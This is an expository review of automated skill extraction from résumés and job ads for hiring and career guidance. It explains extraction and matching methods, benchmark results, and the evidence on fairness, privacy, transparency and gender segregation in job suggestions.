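# Fairness, privacy, transparency and control in automated skill extraction for hiring and career guidance

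## What automated skill extraction does and where it is used

Automated skill extraction uses software to find the skills that a text states or implies and record them as structured data that a computer can count, sort and compare. The texts are mostly résumés and job advertisements, but they also include online profiles and chatbot conversations. Employers use the results to search for candidates and rank applicants. Employment services and career websites use them to suggest jobs and courses.

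"Skill" has a broad meaning in this field. *Natural Language Processing for Human Resources* (Otani, Bhutani and Hruschka, 2024) uses it for every kind of proficiency, from technical expertise and knowledge to the ability to learn something new. By that definition, driving a forklift, speaking Polish and staying calm with customers are all skills.

Employers automated parts of this work long before the current generation of AI. Older recruitment software looked for exact keywords, so a search for "accountant" could miss a résumé that said "account specialist". *Artificial Intelligence and Labour Market Matching*, an OECD working paper (Broecke, 2023), describes newer tools that also search for a word's known synonyms. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of 40 works (Zhao and Wei, 2026), reports that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, entered recruitment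 software from 2023 onwards. These models now extract requirements from job advertisements, fill out sparse résumés and compare candidates with one another.

### From a résumé line to a ranking

Suppose that a shop worker's résumé contains the line "ran the stockroom and trained new staff".

The system first needs a record of the worker's skills. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Forster, Autischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how workers can provide one by uploading a résumé, typing skills into a form, or talking to a chatbot or an interviewer. Each method can lose information. An unusual page layout can garble an uploaded résumé, and people who fill in forms forget skills or misunderstand the categories. A chatbot also chooses which question to ask next and when to stop, so the record depends partly on the questions.

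Next, the software looks for text that expresses a skill. It should keep "ran the stockroom", for example, and ignore the worker's address. Vásquez-Rodríguez, Audrin and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Human Perspective to AI-based Candidate Screening* that résumés make this hard because they consist largely of fragments and bullet points, and people from different industries and cultures write them differently. A simple word list will catch "Python" but may well miss "ran the stockroom". Extraction methods differ a good deal in how they handle such phrases.

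Workers and employers can describe the same work in different words. To make the descriptions comparable, the software maps each phrase to a skill taxonomy, a fixed catalogue of skills. The main European one is ESCO (European Skills, Competences, Qualifications and Occupations), which the European Commission runs and which covers 3,039 occupations and 13,939 skills in 28 languages. The phrase "trained new staff" closely matches the ESCO skill *train employees*, which CompetenceBase's copy of the entry defines as guiding employees through a process that teaches them what the job requires. "Ran the stockroom" is harder to map because it could mean ordering goods, supervising people or carrying boxes.

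The American counterpart is the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), which the US Department of Labor maintains. As of August 2026, it had data from workers and occupational experts on 912 occupations, according to its release notes, O*NET's *What's New?* (2026). Some companies keep their own catalogues. TechTarget reported that LinkedIn developed one of about 40,000 skills from what it learned from its users, and later mapped the relationships between those skills.

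Many systems do the mapping with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Sun (2026), in *Contrastive Bi-Encoder Models for Multi-Label Skill Extraction*, built such a system for Chinese job advertisements. A language model turns each sentence into 128 numbers, and does the same in advance for every ESCO skill description. The program then computes the cosine similarity between the sentence and each skill, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. It keeps the closest skills and drops any below a cut-off. In an invented example, a worker's phrase "trained new staff" might score 0.82 against "train employees", 0.74 against an entry on mentoring and 0.30 against one on stocktaking. Raising the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.8 would then reduce the number of skills credited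 to the worker from two to one.

The cut-off therefore trades precision against recall. Precision is the share of reported skills that are actually in the text, and recall is the share of skills in the text that the system reports. If a résumé shows ten skills and the software reports eight, six of them correctly, precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. A stricter cut-off usually raises precision and lowers recall. Sun puts precision first in a preliminary filter, which discards sentences that probably contain no skill. This choice is sensible for labour-market statistics, but less obviously so for a person whose only mention of a skill is in a discarded sentence.

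"Trained new staff" yields a stated skill, which is one that the person or the text names. Many systems also add inferred skills, which they judge likely from other information, such as a job title. Broecke gives the example of VDAB, the public employment service of Flanders in Belgium, whose software suggests a truck driving licence for any profile that lists "truck driver" as work experience. That inference is nearly safe. For the shop worker, a system might add "uses stock-control software", but this would be a guess, because many stockrooms keep paper records.

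These inferences come from skills that occurred together in past data, or from a taxonomy's links between occupations and skills. In December 2025, the European Commission's *ESCO v1.2.1* (2025) revised those links for occupations that had too many skills attached. After such an update, a system that fills profiles from job titles could credit a person with fewer skills for the same title.

The software stores the result as a skill profile, a structured list of one person's skills. A well-designed system also stores each skill's provenance, meaning the source and passage it came from. Without this record, nobody can later distinguish skills the worker wrote down, such as "train employees", from those the worker did not, such as the stock-control software. Broecke notes that a recruiter who can see which skills are inferred can ask the candidate about them.

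The software processes the job advertisement in a similar way and then compares the two lists. Vásquez-Rodríguez and colleagues describe the working assumption that similarity between the résumé and the job offer approximates the candidate's suitability. The result is a match score, a number that expresses how well a skill profile fits a job. In the simplest version, a profile with four of the five skills listed for a warehouse job scores 80%. Commercial tools often add other factors, including the employer's past hiring decisions. Zhao and Wei object to treating all such numbers as one "AI match score". A single number can blur the separate questions of whether a person can do a job, whether they want it and whether they will answer a message.

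Finally, the software sorts people or jobs by score. On a large platform, a fast search first pulls a pool of candidates from the database, then filters remove those who fail a firm requirement, and a slower model ranks the rest. Zhao and Wei point out that even the best ranking model cannot bring back a qualified person whom the first search missed. They also argue that missing evidence should be treated as "unknown". The shop worker may have a forklift licence that their résumé omits, but a filter that treats a blank as a "no" will remove them.

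### Who uses the profiles, and who decides

The same profile can serve quite different purposes.

| Use | What the software produces | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant screening | A ranking or shortlist of people who applied | The employer's recruiter or hiring manager |
| Candidate search | A list of people who fit a vacancy, whether or not they applied | The recruiter, who chooses whom to contact |
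| Internal staffing | Openings that suit current employees | The employee, who applies, and then the manager |
| Job suggestions | A personal list of vacancies or occupations | The jobseeker |
| Course suggestions | Training that would close the gap between a profile and a job | The learner, sometimes with an adviser |
| Public employment services | Suggested skills and jobs, and an order in which to contact jobseekers | A caseworker, together with the jobseeker |

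The last column simplifies what happens in practice. Broecke found that some platforms that offer employers a selected pool of talent admit high scorers automatically and send only low scorers to a human reviewer. The staffing company Randstad has used a chatbot that questions candidates for about 20 minutes and passes a score to its consultants, who make the decision but start from that score. The software's influence is harder to notice in candidate search, because a person who does not appear in the results has no application pending and no reason to ask what happened.

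Individuals have more say in internal staffing. IBM's Blue Matching tool recommended internal openings to employees, who could confirm the skills it associated with their earlier jobs. About 50,000 employees were using it voluntarily in 2018.

Public employment services combine several of these uses. The French service, then called Pôle Emploi, introduced a tool that reads a jobseeker's CV and suggests skills the person probably has but did not mention. A caseworker confirms or rejects each suggestion after an interview. VDAB's Jobbereik application takes an occupation and lists others that need similar skills, along with the skills the person would still have to learn. VDAB's Next Step model estimates the chance that someone will find work within six months, using data that include skills, age, place of residence and clicks on the VDAB website. VDAB shows caseworkers only the group in which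 the model places a jobseeker and withholds the individual score so that it does not sway their decisions about support.

Broecke's examples date from 2023 or earlier, and the software has since become more autonomous. Zhao and Wei describe recruiting agents, which are programs that can search the web for candidates, ask for missing information and, with permission, contact people. None of the 40 works they coded establishes that such a system can safely make the final employment decision by itself.

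### What a mistake costs

Suppose the software misses "train employees" in the shop worker's résumé. If the worker has applied for a supervisor's job, the score drops, and the application may fall below the point where the recruiter stops reading. The job then goes to someone else before anyone could find the error, and the worker probably receives a standard rejection that doesn't explain the cause.

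In career guidance, the same omission removes supervisory jobs from a list of suggestions. The damage is easier to repair here, because the worker can still apply for those jobs and a caseworker may bring up the missing skill at the next meeting. But the damage also has more time to build up, since a person who never sees supervisory work among the suggestions may stop considering it. Forster and colleagues warn that such effects can accumulate over repeated recommendations, and that a system can shape access to jobs before any employer ranks anyone.

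When the software credits people with skills they don't have, the effect depends on how the profile is used. A job applicant wrongly credited with stock-control experience might gain an interview at another applicant's expense. If the same error hides a gap in the profile of someone looking for training, the software does not suggest the course that person needs. A cut-off that suits one use can therefore be wrong for another, even when the profile is the same.

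### The case for matching on skills

Recruiters have long relied on degrees and job titles as shortcuts because they read résumés quickly. They spend an average of ten seconds on each one, according to research cited by Vásquez-Rodríguez and colleagues, and in that time they can spot a university and a title but little else. The shop worker has no degree, and their title is "shop assistant". A search for graduates or team leaders will skip this person, but a search for people who can train employees may find them.

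That is the core argument for skills-based hiring, which puts skills ahead of credentials. The OECD's *A Skills-First Labour Market* applies it to whole economies, arguing that adults increasingly learn new skills outside formal education, so employers who look only at degrees narrow their pool of talent. Credentials still count, as a complement to skills. Automated extraction makes this approach practical at scale, since no recruiter can read thousands of résumés closely enough to find what people did under unpromising job titles. It can also help jobseekers directly by suggesting skills they forgot to list and occupations they had not considered.

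Recruiters have moved some way toward skills-based hiring. The OECD blog post *Dear AI-chatbot, Will I get the job?* reports that in OECD countries an average of 12% of candidate searches on digital platforms use skills filters, while 2% rely only on educational qualifications. It also reports that the number of US roles that dropped a degree requirement rose fivefold between 2014 and 2022. Neither figure measures hires, and a recruiter who filters by skill can still choose a candidate with a degree.

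Better software will not remove some other obstacles. OECD's *Empowering the Workforce in the Context of a Skills-First Approach* lists unequal access to digital tools and the difficulty of validating skills. A claim such as "trained new staff" rests on the worker's word, without the examining body that stands behind a degree. The study's chapter *Practical Considerations for a Skills-First Approach* adds the risks of bias and of weaker protections for workers.

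### Four concerns

Fairness means that people with the same abilities get comparable profiles, scores and suggestions, whatever group they belong to. The law forbids discrimination based on protected characteristics, which in the European Union include sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability and age. A system that does not record these traits can still respond to them through proxies, which are pieces of information that reveal a trait without naming it. First names often indicate sex, and a graduation year indicates approximate age. Skills and careers also contain proxies. *JobHop v2* (2026), a dataset of careers that a language model extracted from Flemish résumés and coded in ESCO, comes with a warning that the standard vocabulary does not eliminate the biases in the underlying careers.

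Privacy concerns what a system collects about a person, what it infers beyond that, and who can see or reuse the result. The stock-control entry is personal information about the shop worker even though the worker never supplied it.

Transparency is the extent to which candidates, recruiters and outside auditors can find out that a system is in use, what it has recorded and why it produced a given score or suggestion.

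Controllability means that people can correct a profile and overrule a ranking or suggestion, and that doing so changes what happens next. If the shop worker deletes the stock-control entry, the software also has to update any score it has already calculated from that entry.

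## Reading skills from text: whose skills are missed or invented

Even good systems often miss some skills and invent others, and the balance between these errors depends largely on how the software reads the text.

### How the extractors work

*Enhancing Job Matching* (Saroglou, Diamantaras and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that marks phrases first and looks them up afterwards. A language model labels each word B if it begins a skill, I if it continues one, and O if it is outside any skill. In "ran the stockroom and trained new staff", the correct labels are B-I-I for both "ran the stockroom" and "trained new staff", and O for the "and" between them. The software then computes an embedding for each marked phrase and picks the nearest ESCO entry. Errors are fairly easy to trace because every skill in the profile points back to a phrase, but a phrase that the model fails to mark is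 never looked up.

Paired encoders, such as the one that Sun built, skip the marking and compare the whole sentence with every catalogue entry. What counts as similar depends on training. Sun had a language model write artificial job-ad sentences for each skill, then trained the encoder to score the right skill above wrong ones. For a sentence *t*, a right skill *s⁺* and a wrong skill *s⁻*, the training penalty is:

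max(0, 0.5 − sim(*t*, *s⁺*) + sim(*t*, *s⁻*))

Suppose "trained new staff" scores 0.8 against "train employees" and 0.6 against a wrong entry. The penalty is 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.6 = 0.3, and it falls to zero only when the right skill scores at least 0.5 higher than the wrong one. The encoder therefore gets good at matching the kind of sentence it saw in training, here sentences from job ads.

A single embedding can blur a sentence that mentions several skills. Decorte, Van Hautte and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Text Encoders for Labor Market Analysis*, address this with a model called ConTeXT-match, which compares the skill with each word separately:

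match(*x*, *s*) = Σ αⱼ · cos(*x*ⱼ, *s*)

Here *x*ⱼ is the embedding of the *j*th word (strictly, word fragment), and the weights αⱼ add up to 1. Words closely related to the skill get more weight. For the skill "train employees", "trained" and "staff" should get most of the weight and "stockroom" very little.

The newest approach is to ask a large language model to list the skills in a text. Many systems first use an encoder to fetch a shortlist from the catalogue, then ask the language model to choose from it or reorder it. *From Lexical Baselines to Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Disansa, Samarasinghe and Gunawardena, 2026) compared such designs on a catalogue of 147 digital skills. Each system received one-sentence summaries of 30 European IT roles and had to name the skills that experts had assigned to them. A language model without a shortlist was right more often than an encoder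 search followed by language-model scoring (precision of 0.44 against 0.27), but it found half as many of the assigned skills (recall of 0.12 against 0.24).

Those recall figures are very low, partly because one sentence gives little evidence for about six skills, and partly because the catalogue's publisher had renamed or retired the entries behind 31% of the expert assignments. Even a perfect system could not have exceeded a recall of 0.69. Four of the ten models that Disansa and colleagues tried without a shortlist also sometimes used up their output allowance on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The worst did so for nine of the 30 roles. In a live system, that would leave an applicant with an empty profile unless the software checked for empty output.

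The choice of extraction method can greatly change a person's skill profile. Vásquez-Rodríguez and colleagues ran three extractors on the same 46 résumés from hospitality students. Human annotators found an average of 24 distinct skills per résumé, while a rule-based system found 13, a phrase-marking model 36 and a language model 50. Longer lists can include errors, as when the phrase-marking model, which had been trained on job advertisements, returned "my vision" and "nexus" as skills. The sample is small and the language model, Mixtral 8x7B, is old. Still, the same résumé could give a person 13 skills with one employer and 50 with another.

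### What the benchmark scores mean

In the more recent WorkRB challenge of 2026, contestants ranked ESCO skills for short texts, mostly sentences from English job advertisements. *Grading the Unannotated* (Veys, Gasco and Decorte, 2026) reports on 154 valid submissions, after removing 61 whose rankings reproduced answer labels that were already public. Submissions were scored by nDCG@100, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system places the most relevant skills nearest the top of its first 100. The winner scored 0.846, the best baseline model 0.629 and a keyword search 0.225.

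Skill-extraction benchmarks have long relied on incomplete answer keys. Annotators mark a handful of correct skills per sentence, and the usual scoring treats every other entry in the catalogue as equally wrong. If an annotator labels "trained new staff" only as "train employees", a system that proposes a sensible entry on mentoring gets no more credit than one that proposes "design hair style".

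The WorkRB organisers replaced this with grades from 0 to 4, based on a language model's answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about each sentence and skill. The questions were whether the two belong to the same occupational field, whether the sentence mentions or implies the skill's activity, whether the skill is specific enough to be central, and whether it means the same as a skill that a human had already marked. Among the twelve best teams, the order under the new grades had almost no relation to the order under the old labels (a rank correlation of 0.06), and the winner would have come twelfth.

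The old labels mainly hid irrelevant suggestions further down the list. On average, 9 of the winner's first 100 skills were irrelevant to the sentence, compared with 34 to 37 for the trained baselines and 79 for keyword search. Incomplete labels also damage training. Training one of the winner's components on the old labels lowered the winner's score by 0.076, because 60% to 72% of the supposedly wrong answers in a sample of the training material were relevant.

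A human expert regraded 280 pairs and found the language model's new grades too generous on 29% of them and too strict on 12%. Many contestants also used language models, and similarities between those models and the grading model may have raised some scores.

Human annotators disagree too. Decorte and colleagues had 12 AI experts label 111 job advertisements with every ESCO skill that applied, grouping near-duplicates such as "machine learning" and "utilise machine learning". Agreement between two people who labelled the same advertisement averaged 0.44 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. ConTeXT-match scored about 0.40 against the same labels, close to the experts' agreement with one another. Any claim about "missed" skills therefore depends on whose list serves as the answer key, and the model's score does not mean that 60% of its output was wrong.

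Job advertisements are also easier to obtain than résumés, and good results on one don't guarantee good results on the other. *JobMatchAI* (2026) reports a test on 45 labelled résumés in which a new skill extractor had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.12. The simpler tool it was meant to improve on had a precision of 0.41 and a recall of 0.60. At the new extractor's recall, it would find about three of the 25 skills on a résumé. A buyer who checked only whether the reported skills were correct would have rated it highly despite the skills it missed.

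### How a recall gap becomes a selection gap

All these scores are averages, and two people can fare very differently under the same average. Employers' cut-offs can then magnify the difference.

Take an invented case. A job asks for a list of skills, of which two candidates each hold eight. The software passes anyone for whom it finds at least seven. It finds each of the first candidate's skills with probability 0.9 and each of the second candidate's with probability 0.7, perhaps because the second candidate's wording is further from the catalogue's. If each skill is found or missed independently of the others, the chance of passing is the chance of finding exactly seven plus the chance of finding all eight:

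P(pass) = 8*p*⁷(1 − *p*) + *p*⁸

- For *p* = 0.9: 0.3826 + 0.4305 = 0.813, or about 81%.
- For *p* = 0.7: 0.1977 + 0.0576 = 0.255, or about 26%.

The candidates are equally qualified, but a 20-point gap in recall leads to a gap of about 56 points in their chance of passing.

In practice, errors are rarely independent, because an unreadable page layout tends to make the software miss many skills at once. In the extreme case, the software finds either all eight skills or none, and the pass rates are 90% and 70%. For a milder and more realistic case, suppose the software reads two-thirds of the résumés from people like the second candidate well (recall of 0.9) and one-third badly (0.3), so that their average recall is still 0.7. About 54% of these people pass, and almost nobody with a badly read résumé does.

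The formula also assumes that every skill is equally easy to find. If the software always recognises six of a candidate's skills and never the other two, average recall is 75%, but the candidate never passes. Applying again to an employer with the same software won't help. An auditor who knows only each group's average recall therefore can't work out how many people the cut-off will exclude.

### Whose skills are missed

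Unequal recall can also create differences between groups where none exist. *Detecting Soft Skills in ML Engineering Roles CVs* (2026) uses a standard correction for extraction errors:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

The paper puts specificity, the share of absent skills that the software correctly leaves out, at about 0.967. If recall and specificity are the same for everyone, errors shrink real differences between groups. Unequal recall can create a difference where none exists. If half the people in each of two groups have a skill, and recall is 0.9 for one group and 0.7 for the other, software with that specificity reports the skill for 47% of the first group and 37% of the second.

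The paper names this as the real concern, but argues that an error large enough to explain its results isn't credible, since the prompt was the same for everyone and the evaluation sample covered all the job roles and seniority levels. This is only mildly reassuring about fairness, because the same prompt can work better on some people's writing than on others', and a sample spread across job roles provides little evidence about differences by sex or first language. Measuring recall separately for each group would check this directly.

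For a few characteristics, researchers have measured something close to this. Language is the clearest case. Carrino, Estrella and colleagues (2026), in *JobResQA*, wrote 581 recruiter-style questions about 105 pairs of synthetic résumés and job advertisements. They translated everything from English into four other languages, so the content stayed the same. Nine models answered the questions, and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1. Five of the nine show the pattern:

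| Model | English | Spanish | German | Italian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Mistral Small | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

All nine models did best in English. Their weak languages differed, even between closely related models. Llama 3.3 did badly in German and Chinese, and Llama 3.1 in Italian, so an employer would have to test the exact version it uses. The test was limited because it measured question answering, which is related to skill extraction but isn't the same task. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, scores varied widely from question to question, and translated résumés may not read like those of native writers.

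Automated systems can perform about as well in Spanish as in English. TalentCLEF 2026, a research competition, tested the later step of ranking candidates, using 40 jobs and 476 synthetic résumés in each language. Entries were scored by mean average precision, which is highest when all the suitable candidates are ranked above the unsuitable ones. Gasco, Fabregat and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2026* that the best team scored 0.712 in English, 0.716 in Spanish and 0.704 when matching English vacancies to Spanish résumés. The organisers' baseline scored between 0.36 and 0.40. English and Spanish both have plenty of training text, so these results are weak evidence of how well systems would work in smaller languages.

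The same competition tested whether gendered wording affected rankings. The organisers made paired versions of each record that differed only in gender markers, such as names and job titles, and compared the resulting rankings. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the best team scored 0.990, the baseline 0.785 and the lowest team 0.696. A low score means that gendered words moved candidates up or down, but it doesn't show which sex gained. The score also covers the whole matching process, so it can't show how much of the movement came from extraction. Extraction may have helped the best team, which turned résumés into profiles of tasks and skills before ranking them. Gasco and colleagues think this probably reduced the influence of names and gendered titles. They caution that stable rankings under these particular changes don't show that a system is fair in general.

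The evidence on foreign job titles is indirect. Saroglou and colleagues matched 542 Ethiopian vacancies to ESCO occupations. A general-purpose encoder ranked the correct occupation first for 33% of them, and for 50% after further training on Ethiopian job titles. On a separate set of job-ad sentences, however, the same training reduced the share for which the encoder ranked a correct skill first from 22% to 18%. The study had no European comparison group, so it doesn't measure a disadvantage, but it shows how much local training data can matter. *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2025* (2025) similarly reports that training strategy mattered more than model size alone in a competition that included matching job titles in English, Spanish, German and Chinese.

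The other risks rest on arguments about how extractors work. Forster and colleagues describe several of these risks, including garbled page layouts, without measurements. Dialect and second-language writing can differ from the sentences a model saw in training. A model that gives more weight to confident language may extract a skill from "I led staff training" but miss it in "I helped the new people settle in", even if both people did the same work. In a chatbot interview, the gap could widen if the confident person also gets better follow-up questions. Counterfactual tests could measure several of these effects.

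One part of WorkRB used phrases that share few words with the catalogue entry, such as "manage gum conditions" for "provide periodontal treatment". The winner scored 0.848 on these, about the same as its overall result, so unfamiliar wording alone does not necessarily make the best systems fail. But the phrases came from ESCO's own lists of alternative names, which are tidier than a résumé written hurriedly in a second language. Veys and colleagues acknowledge that their challenge does not test who benefits from the rankings.

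Results from Disansa and colleagues give some support to the concern about modest wording. Their systems also had to assign each skill one of seven levels of responsibility. The encoder search used the level of the catalogue description most similar to the text. For the skills it named correctly, it came within one level of the experts' choice only 44% of the time, compared with 90% for the prompted language model. The inputs were role summaries, not self-descriptions, but a method this sensitive to phrasing could easily place a modest writer too low.

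The skills catalogue itself is a further obstacle for people whose work was unpaid or informal. In the job-ad benchmark that Saroglou and colleagues used, 981 of 2,406 labelled skill phrases (41%) have the label "unknown" instead of an ESCO entry. Some of these phrases may be too vague to match any entry, so the figure may overstate the gaps in the catalogue. But they come from formal job ads, which should fit an occupational catalogue best. Someone who spent five years caring for a parent or selling food at a market will probably describe that work in terms that match the catalogue even less well. They may also have no job title, and without one, software that infers skills from titles can't infer any.

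### Skills that nobody claimed

Many invented skills come from superficial matches. One mid-ranked WorkRB system suggested "computational fluid dynamics" for a text about Microsoft Dynamics, which is business software, and "operate cutting equipment" for a software "cut-over". Its first five suggestions included a completely unrelated skill for 15% of the job-ad sentences, compared with 4% for the winner.

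Catalogue names can also mislead. ESCO has an entry named "guide staff", which sounds right for a shop worker who trained new colleagues, but its description is about keeping a team informed of the rules on grants. Software that compares only names could therefore credit the shop worker with a grants skill they don't have.

Software can invent even more skills when it infers them from job titles. In another TalentCLEF 2026 task, systems had to retrieve the relevant skills from a job title alone. The answer key listed an average of 184 skills per title, divided into core skills, which the job requires everywhere, and contextual skills, which depend on the employer or industry. The best team scored 0.807 on a scale similar to WorkRB's, against 0.620 for the baseline. Retrieving skills this way is useful for describing occupations, but a person can hold a title without having every skill relevant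 to it. Software that copied the whole list into a profile would credit a person with contextual skills they never needed at their own workplace.

These additions favour people with conventional careers. The software infers many skills from a standard title at a formal employer, fewer from an unusual title, and may infer none from unpaid work. Applicants who copy the wording of the job advertisement probably gain too, at least where the software relies on keywords. In WorkRB, keyword search filled 36% of the available places for the most relevant skills but about 10% of those for moderately relevant ones, largely because the most relevant skills more often shared words with the text.

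A third candidate in the earlier example might hold only six of the required skills but have a job title from which the software always infers two more. The software finds each of the six real skills with probability 0.9, and this candidate passes if it finds at least five of them. The chance of that is 6 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1 + 0.9⁶, or about 89%. Unless the employer limits what the software may add to a profile, the least qualified of the three candidates is the most likely to pass.

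## Matching by skills: how job and course suggestions repeat occupational segregation

Most nurses are women, and most roofers are men. Skills-based matching could reduce this segregation, because it can suggest work that people have the skills for but have never done. Experts interviewed for *Bias and discrimination risks in skills-based recruitment* (Adhikari, Vethman and van Genabeek, 2023) expected it to help jobseekers move into new sectors. *STEP* (Johary, Bied and colleagues, 2026) cites randomised trials in public employment services in which pointing jobseekers to suitable alternative occupations improved their labour market outcomes.

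But the same software can also keep people in occupations dominated by their own sex, even if it has no record of anyone's sex.

### From a list of skills to a list of jobs

The simplest systems join all the skills in a profile into one text and compute its embedding. They do the same for the skills that a taxonomy lists under each occupation, or for the skills in each vacancy. They then rank the occupations or vacancies by cosine similarity to the profile and show the closest. In an invented example, the shop worker's profile might score 0.81 against shop supervisor, 0.74 against call-centre team leader, 0.70 against warehouse team leader and 0.45 against electrician. If the system showed only the top two, it would leave out warehouse team leader, which scores almost as high as call-centre team leader.

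Suggesting courses takes an extra step, because the course closest to a person's profile often teaches what they already know. The system first picks a target occupation, then removes from that occupation's list the skills the person already has, and looks for courses that teach the rest. If it never picks warehouse jobs as targets, it won't suggest a forklift course either.

Other systems learn from past careers. Johary and colleagues built one that uses a person's previous jobs, the time between them and the person's education to rank ESCO occupations by how likely each is to come next. They rate a prediction better the higher it ranks the job the person took. This is a sensible test of forecasting, but a system that did perfectly on it would also reproduce the moves people made because employers had turned them down elsewhere.

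Some recommenders have used sex as an input. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) summarises research by Zhang and Kuhn on Chinese job boards, where such recommenders suggested systematically different jobs to men and women. In *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations* (2021), a recommender that took sex into account suggested computer science and mechanical engineering only to men.

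Removing obvious gender cues does not necessarily make job suggestions fairer. According to *Closing the Gender Wage Gap* (2022), the jobs that one recommender suggested to women paid about 3.1% less on average than those it suggested to men. After gendered words were replaced, the gap was about 3.6%. In finance and accounting, it was about 13% both before and after.

Matching by skills can repeat occupational segregation partly because occupations with similar proportions of women often involve similar work. Nurses and dental assistants share many tasks, so each job ranks high among the matches for the other. The way people describe their work also matters. *The Resume Paradox* (Minot, Maier et al., 2023) compared how men and women in the same US occupations described their work. It used embeddings to match these descriptions to O*NET's standard work activities, then checked how high each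 person's real occupation ranked. In computer and mathematical occupations it ranked higher for men, and in office and administrative occupations it ranked higher for women. A job recommender that worked this way would tend to rank programming jobs higher for male programmers than for female programmers. Part of the difference may reflect real specialisation. Female software developers' résumés contained "requirements" and "tests" more often, while men's more often contained "embedded" and "hardware".

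The embeddings can also add gender associations. *Unified Work Embeddings* (2025) tests whether sentences about men are closer to engineering job titles, and sentences about women closer to titles in the arts. The effect size, for which 0 means no association, was 1.16 in a general-purpose encoder and 1.57 after further training on job titles and skills. The paper calls this analysis preliminary, and it didn't test whether these associations would lead to worse suggestions for anyone.

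### The TNO study

The Dutch research organisation TNO made an early attempt to measure the effect on suggestions. In *Gender mobility in the labor market with skills-based matching models*, Adhikari, Vethman and colleagues (2023) used the detailed work activities listed in O*NET as each occupation's skills, and added the share of women in each occupation from US labour statistics.

The researchers simulated matches between jobseekers and vacancies because the organisations that hold real data keep it private. They counted two random sets of five skills as a good match if both came from the same occupation, and as a bad match if they came from different ones. This gave 3,940 pairs, half good and half bad, which they split equally between training and testing.

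The nine models combined three ways of turning skills into numbers with three ways of comparing the results. A bag of words counts words and two-word phrases. Word2vec gives each word a fixed list of numbers and averages them over the text, while Sentence-BERT also takes the surrounding words into account. The models compared the results using cosine similarity, Euclidean distance (the straight-line distance between two points) or metric learning, which uses the training pairs to determine which differences matter.

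They measured accuracy by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen good pair gets a better score than a randomly chosen bad pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The second measure, gender segregation risk, concerns the suggestions. For each occupation *i*, the researchers drew five of its skills, found the ten other occupations with the best match scores, and averaged the share of women in those ten. The risk is the correlation across all occupations:

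risk = corr(*fᵢ*, *nᵢ*)

Here *fᵢ* is the share of women in occupation *i*, and *nᵢ* is the average share in its ten closest matches. A value near 1 means that the higher the share of women in someone's current occupation, the higher the share in the suggested ones.

| Text representation | Comparison | AUC | Gender segregation risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | Cosine | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Bag of words | Metric learning | 0.90 | 0.60 |
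| Bag of words | Euclidean | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Word2vec | Cosine | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Word2vec | Metric learning | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Word2vec | Euclidean | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Sentence-BERT | Cosine | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Sentence-BERT | Metric learning | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Sentence-BERT | Euclidean | 0.90 | 0.67 |

All nine models reproduced the existing segregation to some degree, although none had sex as an input. The bag-of-words model, which counts words, had the highest risk when used with cosine similarity, so modern language models aren't needed to produce the effect. Adhikari and colleagues preferred the bag of words with metric learning, which lowered the risk by 0.12 but also lowered AUC by 0.04. They gave no margins of error, so some of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

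### How much of the correlation is a fault?

A useful system should probably show some correlation. Adhikari and colleagues point out that a model with random scores would make random suggestions, so its risk would be about zero. It would also be useless, because it would suggest roofing to a nurse as readily as another health care job. Across the nine models, accuracy and risk mostly rise together (the correlation between the two columns is about 0.85).

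Part of this trade-off is built into the simulation, which counts two sets of skills as a good match only if they come from the same occupation. A sensible move from dental assistant to another clinical job therefore counts as an error. A high AUC shows that a model can recognise the job someone already has, which is not much help to a person who wants a different one. The two sets in a good pair could also share some skills, which probably helped the word-counting models.

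Another weakness of correlation is that it measures how consistently two things move together, but not how much one changes with the other. Suppose women hold 10%, 50% and 90% of the jobs in three occupations. If the suggestions for these occupations average 45%, 50% and 55% women, the correlation is 1, even though all three lists are nearly balanced. It is also 1 if the suggestions average 10%, 50% and 90% women. The slope is different in the two cases. For each extra percentage point of women in the present occupation, the share of women in the suggestions rises by 0.125 points in the first case and by 1 point in the second.

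For the TNO figures, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the spread of the list averages and divided by the spread of the occupations' own shares. Averages of ten numbers usually vary less than single numbers. If that holds here, even at a risk of 0.72, someone whose occupation is 40 points more female than average would get suggestions that are at most about 29 points more female than average. On this reading, the models repeat existing segregation in a weaker form rather than deepen it.

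To separate real similarity from stereotype, an evaluator needs a baseline, and each of the obvious candidates has a drawback.

- **Equal lists for both sexes.** *Fairness of recommender systems in the recruitment domain* (2023), a survey, found that studies of job recommenders all used a standard called demographic parity. Under this standard, some property of the suggestions, such as average salary, must have the same distribution for men and women. It takes no account of skills, so a system could fail simply because its male and female users had trained for different work.
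- **Real job moves.** *The Structure of Occupational Mobility in France* (2024) maps men's and women's moves between occupations separately and finds that the two networks differ. If a system's suggestions were more segregated than the moves people actually make, the software would be adding something. But real moves already reflect discrimination and earlier advice, so a system that merely matched them would not be in the clear.
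- **Independent judgements of the work.** Experts could rate how well the tasks of one job prepare someone for another, without seeing job titles or the share of women. This comes closest to the question, but it is expensive, and the experts may still recognise the jobs.

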